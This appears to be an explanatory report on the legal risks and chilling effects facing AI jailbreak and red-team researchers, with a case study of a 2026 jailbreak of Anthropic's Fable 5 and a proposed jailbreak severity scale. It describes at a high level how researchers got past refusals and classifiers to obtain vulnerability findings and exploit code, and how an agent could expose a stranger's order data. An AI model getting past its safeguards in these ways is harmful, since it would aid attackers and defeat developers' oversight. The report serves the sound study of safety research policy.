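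In June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone "who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, section 4; Federal Register, 2026). The order cites section 1030 and the laws against identity fraud and wire fraud, and it mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose.

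The order is aimed at people who use AI to break into things, while a jailbreaker is usually trying to break the AI itself. It creates no new crime, because it applies only to access that is already illegal, so it changes little for somebody who tests a chatbot from their own account. But it has no exception for good-faith research, and it makes a federal case more likely for a researcher whose AI agent enters a system without permission. The order doesn't repeal the 2022 policy, but that researcher would depend on a prosecutor giving the policy more weight than the new priority.

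### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had in mind measures like DVD encryption, but security researchers worried that the ban also covered their work. In 2001, the recording industry threatened a group led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten over a paper on defeating music protection. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one now protects good-faith security research.

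That exemption has the same limitation as the Justice Department's policy, whose definition closely follows the exemption's. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers therefore asked for another exemption to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for better legal protection of security research, supported the request. One of its supporting statements was *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, by Boucher, an online-safety researcher. An image-generation company had banned him after he published a flaw that let users produce nude images of people without their consent. Boucher feared that opening a second account to check whether the company had fixed the flaw would violate the DMCA.

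In October 2024, the Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, including terms and account bans, and not from section 1201. It also doubted that much ordinary red teaming, such as sending prompts to a chatbot, involved circumvention. It agreed that the research was valuable but suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to deal with the problem.

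The researchers lost their bid for an exemption, but for a reason that is fairly good news for them. If a jailbreak prompt isn't circumvention, the person who types it doesn't need an exemption. This makes sense, because a jailbreak usually gives the user new text, not access to the company's protected software. The reasoning is less reassuring when the output is itself a copyrighted work, as when ChatGPT leaked passages of its training data. The Copyright Office's view also doesn't bind a judge in a private lawsuit. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if a judge counted every prompt as a separate act, damages for a test with 1,000 prompts would start at $200,000. That outcome is improbable, but the amount helps explain why a freelancer without a lawyer might give up.

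The next exemptions are due in October 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for one covering AI research. The Librarian refused the first request, so supporters can't use the simplified procedure for renewing an existing exemption and would have to make the whole case again.

Companies do use these laws against people who bypass AI safeguards for worse reasons than research. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group under section 1030 and the DMCA, accusing it of using stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI image service, getting around its filters and selling that access to others. The stolen credentials make that an easy case, and a good-faith researcher with a personal account wouldn't have any.

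### Sexual images of children

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a serious crime regardless of the tester's motive. US prosecutors must generally show that the person acted knowingly, but a researcher who deliberately runs this test does act knowingly, and federal law has no general exception for research. The federal CSAM law covers computer-made images that are indistinguishable from real photographs of a child, as well as altered images of an identifiable child. A separate obscenity law can apply even if the child doesn't exist.

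A narrow defense to possession covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It helps a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use to a researcher who needs to run a test many times to learn how often the safeguard fails.

The companies can't just let the researcher off either, because US law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. OpenAI says its rule applies whether or not any part of the material is AI-generated. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Most matched images already known to the authorities, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. A developer's promise not to sue or suspend researchers would not reduce this risk.

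In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin went slightly in the other direction, throwing out a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge ruled that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material, and the government appealed. The charges over producing and distributing images remained, and the production charge matters more to somebody testing a generator. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act also made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. That law is a reason not to publish examples when reporting a flaw like the one Boucher found.

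As a result, outsiders can't lawfully check one of the safeguards the public cares about most. They can test whether a filter rejects a written request while the image generator is switched off, but only if the developer sets this up. Without the developer's agreement, even the request might look like an attempt to commit the crime.

### The UK and Germany

British researchers have less protection than Americans under computer crime law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized, and it has no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Like the American policy, a defense framed in those terms could leave out research on bias, since a biased answer isn't a vulnerability in the usual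 sense.

The UK has moved further than the US toward allowing tests of whether AI models can produce CSAM. British law on CSAM covers realistic fake photographs. Someone who possesses an illegal image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, and the courts have accepted that genuine research might be one. That defense isn't available to someone who makes an image, as a person testing an image generator does. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorized testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, check whether models can produce this material. An independent researcher who did so without authorization would still be committing a crime.

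In Germany, it is a crime to get around security protections to access data not meant for you. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under this law. He had found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database containing customer data from other companies, and helped expose the problem. A higher court upheld the conviction. In November 2024, the justice ministry published a draft law to protect security researchers, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. Germany's CSAM law also covers realistic artificial images. Its exceptions for official and professional duties would be hard for an independent researcher to claim.

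The Jülich case concerned ordinary software, but it is a useful warning for people who test AI agents because the defendant got into trouble for looking at other people's data, not for criticizing a product.

### One researcher, two tests

Suppose a researcher in California pays for a chatbot and wants to know whether a jailbreak will make it give dangerous advice about drugs. She sends 300 prompts from her own account and saves the answers. Then she finds that an online shop uses the same model in an agent that handles customers' orders. She tries a similar trick there, and the agent shows her a stranger's name, address and purchases.

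| | Chatbot, from her own account | Shop's agent, showing a stranger's order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Broken, unless the developer agreed to the test | Probably broken with the shop, and perhaps with the developer |
| Computer crime law | Probably not broken, since she may use the chatbot | Possibly broken, since she obtained data that was off limits to her |
| Justice Department's 2022 policy | She hardly needs it, and it may not cover dangerous advice | Should help her, if she did no harm and reported the flaw |
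| Executive Order 14409 | Doesn't apply | Could matter if the access was illegal |
| Copyright law | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| Law on CSAM | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Worst realistic outcome | She loses the account | The shop sues her or reports her to the police |

The two tests may use nearly the same words, but the second harms a customer who never agreed to it, and the shop may have to tell people about a data breach. Permission from the model's developer wouldn't be enough, because the developer can't authorize the researcher to look at the shop's records. Anthropic exempts security research from some of its rules only if the system's owner has agreed to it or has a program that invites it.

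She could learn almost the same thing with much less risk by opening two customer accounts at the shop and seeing whether the agent shows one account's order to the other. She would still need the shop's permission to be safe, but she wouldn't have read anyone else's data. If a stranger's record appears anyway, she should stop at the first one. Downloading a thousand records to prove the flaw is serious would make it much harder to argue that she had tried to avoid harm.

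Anthropic's rules also make her responsible if an agent she built to run the tests opens records she never meant it to touch. Criminal law is less strict here, because section 1030 requires intentional access. She would need to show what she had told the agent to do, so she would be wise to keep the instructions and logs.

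## How much research is left undone or unshared because of fear?

A researcher who tests a chatbot from her own account will probably lose the account at worst. But people choose projects based on what they think might happen, so even a small risk could prevent a lot of research. The effect is hard to measure because people who drop projects out of fear don't publish them and usually tell nobody.

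The people who speak up aren't a random sample. Many of them went ahead with their research and got into trouble, or feel strongly about the issue. Leaving out researchers who gave up makes the effect of fear look too small, while leaving out those who have tested models for years without difficulty makes it look too large.

The number of bans doesn't measure how much research fear prevents. Suppose 1,000 people would like to test a company's safeguards, and the company bans 5 percent of those who try. If fear stops 100 of them, the company bans 45 of the remaining 900. If fear stops 800, it bans only 10. A low number of bans may mean that the company is tolerant or that few people dare to test its models.

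### Suspensions on the record

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues that called for a safe harbor. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and said Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't count the cases or check what the researchers were doing when they lost access.

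The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist who, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Losing paid accounts without refunds soon costs hundreds of dollars, and opening new ones was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so the case is first-hand, but it concerns copyright, not jailbreaks. All these suspensions happened before March 2024, so they don't show how the same companies treat researchers now.

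The newer cases mostly involve people who were using a model for security or biology work, not testing its safeguards. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude's new cyber safeguards had interrupted security researchers' work. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions of exploit development and got the same error each time. Once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, Claude could reject even a simple follow-up message, so researchers had to start again. Users of Claude Opus 4.7 also complained of a surge in wrongly blocked requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Blocked requests waste researchers' time but don't close their accounts.

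Anthropic also suspends people by mistake. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that a financial technology firm lost access to Claude and later got it back. The firm wasn't doing safety research, but its case shows that good faith doesn't protect an account from an automated error.

The biology cases are harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of researchers who had used Claude for advanced biology that could also help someone make a weapon. It banned their accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a legitimate scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions. Outsiders mostly have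 to rely on Anthropic's account of which kind of person it banned.

Company statistics are too coarse to answer this question. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 of those bans after 52,000 appeals. If 1,000 of the banned accounts had belonged to good-faith safety researchers, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the total. Anthropic doesn't publish how many researchers it bans, and it may not know.

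### What AI researchers report

Longpre and colleagues also summarized informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. They say that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, then copy whatever proved safe. If so, one suspension can deter many other researchers. Some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts or publish them late. Others choose less sensitive problems, such as testing a model's text output when its images might reveal something worse.

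The authors admit that this sample is skewed, because it leaves out people who decided against safety research, lacked access to a company's models or feared legal liability. They also report that many researchers hesitated to test OpenAI's models even though OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so some of the fear was probably greater than the actual risk. The fear is still harmful, because a researcher who can't tell which rules a company will enforce may reasonably assume the worst.

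In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The letter shows that many people in the field considered the problem serious. But people could sign because they agreed with the proposal, even if they had never abandoned a project, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much research is missing.

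More recent interviews haven't filled the gap. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed 17 people who do red teaming at companies and universities. Questions such as "How would you describe red teaming work?" are good for learning how people do the job, but someone worried about being banned might never mention it. Everyone interviewed was already a red-teamer, so the study couldn't reach people whom fear had kept out of the field.

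*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) alleges more directly that developers have targeted AI researchers for their work and told some to redact their findings. It relies on another source for this and doesn't estimate how often it happens. Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers whether they have dropped or hidden work for fear of a ban or a lawsuit.

### What software researchers report

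The evidence from software security is better. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and with lawyers and other professionals who have helped thousands more. Some researchers abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole subjects because of legal risk. One spent many months in custody. Another lost weight after receiving legal threats over work done in graduate school.

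Some researchers had found vulnerabilities and kept them secret for fear of the consequences, which the authors call "stockpiling". A stranger offered one of these researchers a large sum for their collection and their silence. The researcher says they considered the offer but didn't sell. A stockpile can be dangerous even if its owner means well, because criminals can steal it, buy it or force its owner to hand it over.

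Interviewees named contract law more often than any other area of law, well ahead of anti-hacking laws. That makes the comparison with AI more useful, since anyone who tests a hosted chatbot has agreed to a contract. Threats could disrupt research even when they had little legal basis. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back off, which suggests that researchers without a lawyer may give in to threats that companies would have dropped.

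Pisaniello and colleagues caution that their data don't support numerical comparisons, so they can show that fear stops some research, but not what share of research it stops. Some of the researchers they spoke to carried on despite the risks, and some felt a duty to report what they found.

*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 survey by a working group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had convened, found that 60 percent of security researchers saw the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so most of those who worried about legal action must have been reporting flaws anyway. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of findings that stay secret, and neither would a similar figure from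 a future survey of AI researchers. People who answer a survey about disclosure also probably favor disclosure more than most.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Someone who finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it may not be afraid. The table lists five other explanations and what might distinguish each from fear.

| Explanation | What would point to it instead of fear | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
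| The finder doesn't know where to report | Reports increase when a company advertises an address | Fairly strong. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues so, and many AI companies have no channel |
| Reporting takes too much work | Finders tell one company and skip the rest | Plausible, given the number of forms, but nobody has counted |
| Reporting brings no reward | Finders report more to companies that pay | Mixed. Only 15 percent of researchers in the 2016 survey expected a bounty |
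| The finder is saving the method for a contest or a sale | The method turns up later, when a prize is on offer | Someone tried to buy a software researcher's stockpile. There is little about jailbreaks |
| The finder wants the jailbreak to keep working | The finder shares it with friends but not with the developer | Some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied kept refining jailbreaks for months |

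These explanations account for unreported findings much better than for research that is never done. Someone who doesn't know a company's email address, or who hopes to sell the result, can still test its chatbot. The abandoned projects that Pisaniello and colleagues heard about are therefore the clearest evidence of a chilling effect, though they come from computer science generally, not AI testing in particular.

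People's reasons for not reporting jailbreaks overlap. Suppose a student breaks Gemini's safeguards and can't find a form that accepts jailbreaks. She could keep looking for somewhere to send her report, but putting her name on it would also admit that she broke the rules, so she gives up. In a survey, she might say her main reason was that she didn't know where to send it, although she would have looked harder if she had felt safe. Piao and colleagues also mention that earlier researchers met inconsistent procedures and even hostility when they reported flaws, which could make a finder frightened, discouraged or simply annoyed.

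Companies could separate some of these causes with data they already have. OpenAI widened its legal promise to researchers after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. If fear had been holding back reports, OpenAI's reports should then have increased relative to those at a company whose promise hadn't changed. A company could also start accepting anonymous reports, which few reporting systems allow, and check whether it learns of more serious flaws. Neither comparison appears to be public, and both would be imperfect because models and bounties change at the same time.

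Fear hasn't stopped the field as a whole. Researchers have published many jailbreaks of ChatGPT and other hosted models, and Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen such studies. It is still an open question whether certain people and subjects are missing from this research.

### Who holds back, and from what

Researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally told Pisaniello and colleagues that they felt better protected in industry. Freelancers have no institutional lawyers, and academics' experiences with their universities' lawyers were more often bad than good. One interviewee stressed that university lawyers are there to protect the university, not the researcher.

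But independence doesn't always make people more cautious. Pliny posts jailbreaks openly on X. A university lab may need its OpenAI account for a dozen unrelated studies, so it has more to lose from a ban than a hobbyist who uses the chatbot for fun. The people most likely to hold back are probably those who depend on access and have no contact inside the company. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee made it easier to get into the company's access programs.

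Researchers also seem to face more risk when their findings could cost a company money. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over research like Southen's. Its terms warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Software researchers similarly worry about defamation claims, since a company may say an unflattering result is false. A paper showing that a chatbot's safeguards work well doesn't carry this risk, so fear could make chatbots look safer in published research than they are.

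Research on weapons and child safety is different because some of the caution is justified. The law, as well as company rules, stops outsiders from testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children. To test for weapons risks, a researcher may have to send the same requests that get accounts banned. Some researchers therefore pick safer subjects, so outsiders know least about the failures that would do the most harm. Developers and government institutes do test for weapons risks, but the public has to rely more on what they choose to reveal.

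A researcher can avoid the risk of a ban by testing a model that anyone can download. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing focused on OpenAI's models or on Meta's, such as Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account that could be banned. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted this observation in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) when it turned down the requested exemption for AI research. The Office noted that supporters hadn't identified any case in which research on open models had suffered, which fits its view that the real obstacle is the companies' control over accounts.

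The comparison is imperfect, because researchers also like downloadable models for other reasons: they can examine the internals, and the model doesn't change during a study. OpenAI's models remained popular despite the risk of a ban. Downloadable models can also carry contractual threats. Llama 2's license ended a user's rights if they used its output in an intellectual property lawsuit.

Still, researchers who move to downloadable models learn less about the products that millions of people use. Someone testing a hosted chatbot also tests the classifiers and other protections that the company has put around the model, while someone testing a downloaded copy usually tests only the model.

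### Why companies suspend people

Companies have good reasons to close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include an apparently Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, and a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic chose these as notable cases and says they aren't typical of misuse.

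Two cases give companies reason not to simply trust people who say they are researchers. A Chinese user working on an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defense industry, and an extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If a company promised never to suspend anyone doing good-faith research, people like these would claim to be doing it.

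Bans have limits as well. The group in Yemen had already built tools that work without Claude. In Mali, Anthropic banned a user who had built a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the system runs on local models and kept running. The researchers who led the safe-harbor proposal warn in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that rules can discourage honest researchers from investigating the same weaknesses that malicious users exploit. A ban may disrupt a criminal briefly and also deter a careful academic for years.

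The companies have responded by giving approved researchers special access. OpenAI has given some researchers free or discounted use of its models, and Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people whose legitimate security work its safeguards would otherwise block. Applicants must give Anthropic details about themselves and their organization, describe their work, and confirm that they meet security requirements. Individuals can apply for the lowest of the three levels. The two higher levels require an enterprise plan or API access, with limits of 75 and 25 approved users. Anthropic warns that it may still block some permitted work at every level. The program helps people who use Claude to find security flaws in other software, so it does little for someone who wants to test Claude's own safeguards.

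In 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that companies running programs for outside researchers often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, offered too little funding and could favor researchers who shared the company's views. They granted that a backlog of applications and too few staff might explain some of the silence. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

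Some of these complaints may be out of date, and faster replies would resolve several of them. Researchers' lack of independence is harder to fix, because a researcher with approved access needs the company to renew it and may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it just before reapplying.

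## What happened when a jailbreak report led the US government to act?

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Amazon hadn't published the method, but in June 2026 its chief executive told US officials about the jailbreak. The next day the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide for almost three weeks.

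### From the launch to the order

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and it gave that version only to selected organizations for defensive work, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, came with classifiers that pass sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

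| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both versions. Soon afterwards, Pliny the Liberator claims on X to have jailbroken Fable 5. |
| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both versions just after 5 p.m. Anthropic has switched them off by about 10 p.m. |
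| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5. |

Export controls are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either version. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, explain that the government counts giving a foreigner access to a model as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. The rule therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

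Lutnick seems to have intended that. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him about the letter that night, Lutnick said the goal was to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). CNAS describes the order as the first use of these powers against an AI model.

### Pliny's claim

Pliny publicly claimed to have drawn useful information from Fable 5 on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and he posted screenshots along with what he said was the model's system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said Pliny had worn down the model's own refusals but hadn't gotten past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. It also said that some of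 his answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. The word usually includes getting a model to answer after it has refused, but Anthropic was counting only results that gave real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic's claim about which model wrote the answers is plausible, because Fable 5 hands some requests to Opus 4.8, but only Anthropic has the logs that could confirm or refute it.

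### Amazon's report, and who heard about it

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic sent the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that they used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got results anyway, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing patches.

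Herrera and Nolan give the fullest account of what happened next, mostly from anonymous sources. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. A source in a Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, also said Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

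At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but it is unclear whether they had found jailbreaks of their own. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* collects conflicting versions of events from the Wall Street Journal, Politico and Semafor, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds the two sides' accounts of how Anthropic reacted.

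| Question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Amazon talk to the government? | Jassy brought it up on a call about something else | The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent nearly 24 hours urging it to withdraw the model | It got 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| How did Anthropic react? | It said the issue wasn't real and it would do nothing | It never refused to fix the problem |
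| Had anyone misused the method? | Officials suspected a group linked to China | Officials never raised this with Anthropic, which blocks access from China |

Anthropic probably had the report before the government did. The claim that Amazon told Anthropic promptly may come from Amazon's side, which would want to look responsible, but other evidence is consistent with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on June 12, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, yet said it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. This suggests that the report didn't come from the government. However, a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026) calls the document Moussouris read "the White House's report", so the matter isn't settled.

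If Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch, Anthropic had at most about two days to respond before Jassy spoke to officials. In the case of the ChatGPT leak, researchers gave OpenAI 90 days, and no third party demanded an immediate fix.

### How dangerous was it?

Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing that other models couldn't do. When it tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her, largely agrees. She thinks the researchers made the kind of request that defenders make every day, so blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software.

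This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was, because the researchers tried it on known and planted vulnerabilities, which may have been easy to find. It matters more whether the same method would have got Fable 5 to find a vulnerability that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, whatever answers the researchers got by using it.

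Someone could test this by using the method on difficult vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither has published enough for outsiders to judge, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Anthropic's first description, on June 12, was also milder than its later one. It mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", while the June 30 account also mentioned the exploit code.

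Officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which a White House official said was unrelated. So this case doesn't show that a jailbreak report alone would have shut down another company's model.

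Fable 5 was already known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken it within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance probably wasn't possible. One administration official criticized the company for releasing the model despite knowing a jailbreak could happen, but that standard would rule out almost every model release.

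### What outside experts objected to

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarizes their argument that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They pointed out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which they said could do similar work. By Moussouris's account, however, the other signers hadn't read Amazon's paper, so although they knew what AI models could generally do for an attacker, they couldn't say what this jailbreak did.

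Other critics objected to how the government acted, and their objections didn't depend on how severe Amazon's jailbreak was. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models might need export restrictions, wanted a transparent process with clear rules. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert, told Reuters that the order stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers Lutnick relied on weren't designed for publicly available AI systems.

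One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime. Lutnick's announcement that the controls were over lends this some support, because he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says that when an attempt does get through, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. If each attempt had an independent one percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic's monitoring should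 detect repeated attempts.

A US official told Axios that government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with the National Security Agency, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to more fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But Anthropic was reporting CAISI's opinion of its own product, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published a statement itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes further than Anthropic did, saying that CAISI independently verified the 99 percent figure.

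Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. When it flags a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense. Many organizations that could use the stronger model's help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other US developers to make their filters stricter so that the government doesn't single them out, which would make their models less useful to defenders too.

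### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's rating starts from the sum of its scores on four axes.

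| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | It speeds up even experts | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack takes once someone knows the technique | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
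| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its scores sets a minimum rating, which raters can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to block the method or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

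A jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell would rate zero today because of the first axis. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably also be CJS-0, since Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. So the scale turns the argument Anthropic had been making to the government into a rule.

The rule is sensible, because keeping an answer from people who can easily get it elsewhere protects nobody. But it makes a jailbreak of one company's model look less serious whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. If every developer rated jailbreaks this way, the least careful developer would lower the severity ratings for all of them.

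### What the scale does to a finder's incentives

Publishing a jailbreak raises its score. Suppose one scores 3 on capability gain, 2 on breadth and 3 on ease of weaponization, and the top score for discoverability is 4. If a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential, discoverability scores 0 and the total is 8. If the reporter posts it on X, discoverability scores 4 and the total is 12. Whether that moves the jailbreak up a level depends on the cutoffs.

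Rating a jailbreak higher once it is public makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more attackers can use a method they can read on X and the developer should hurry. But Anthropic also proposes to use the scale to set its response, and this becomes a problem if the rating decides how quickly a developer responds to private reports. A finder who reports privately and hears nothing may realize that publishing is the surest way to get a higher rating. Rehberger learned much the same lesson from vendors who were slow to respond, even without a rating scale.

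Anthropic currently pays nothing for reports to its cyber program, so money doesn't add to the problem. A bounty based on CJS level would pay less to people who kept their methods confidential. A developer could avoid both problems by also rating each private report as if the method were already public, and using that rating to set deadlines and rewards.

The developer also has an incentive to ask for long embargoes or NDAs, because its worst findings look milder for as long as the finders stay quiet. The developer may also decide which reporters count as trusted, so an anonymous hobbyist could keep a secret and still not get the zero.

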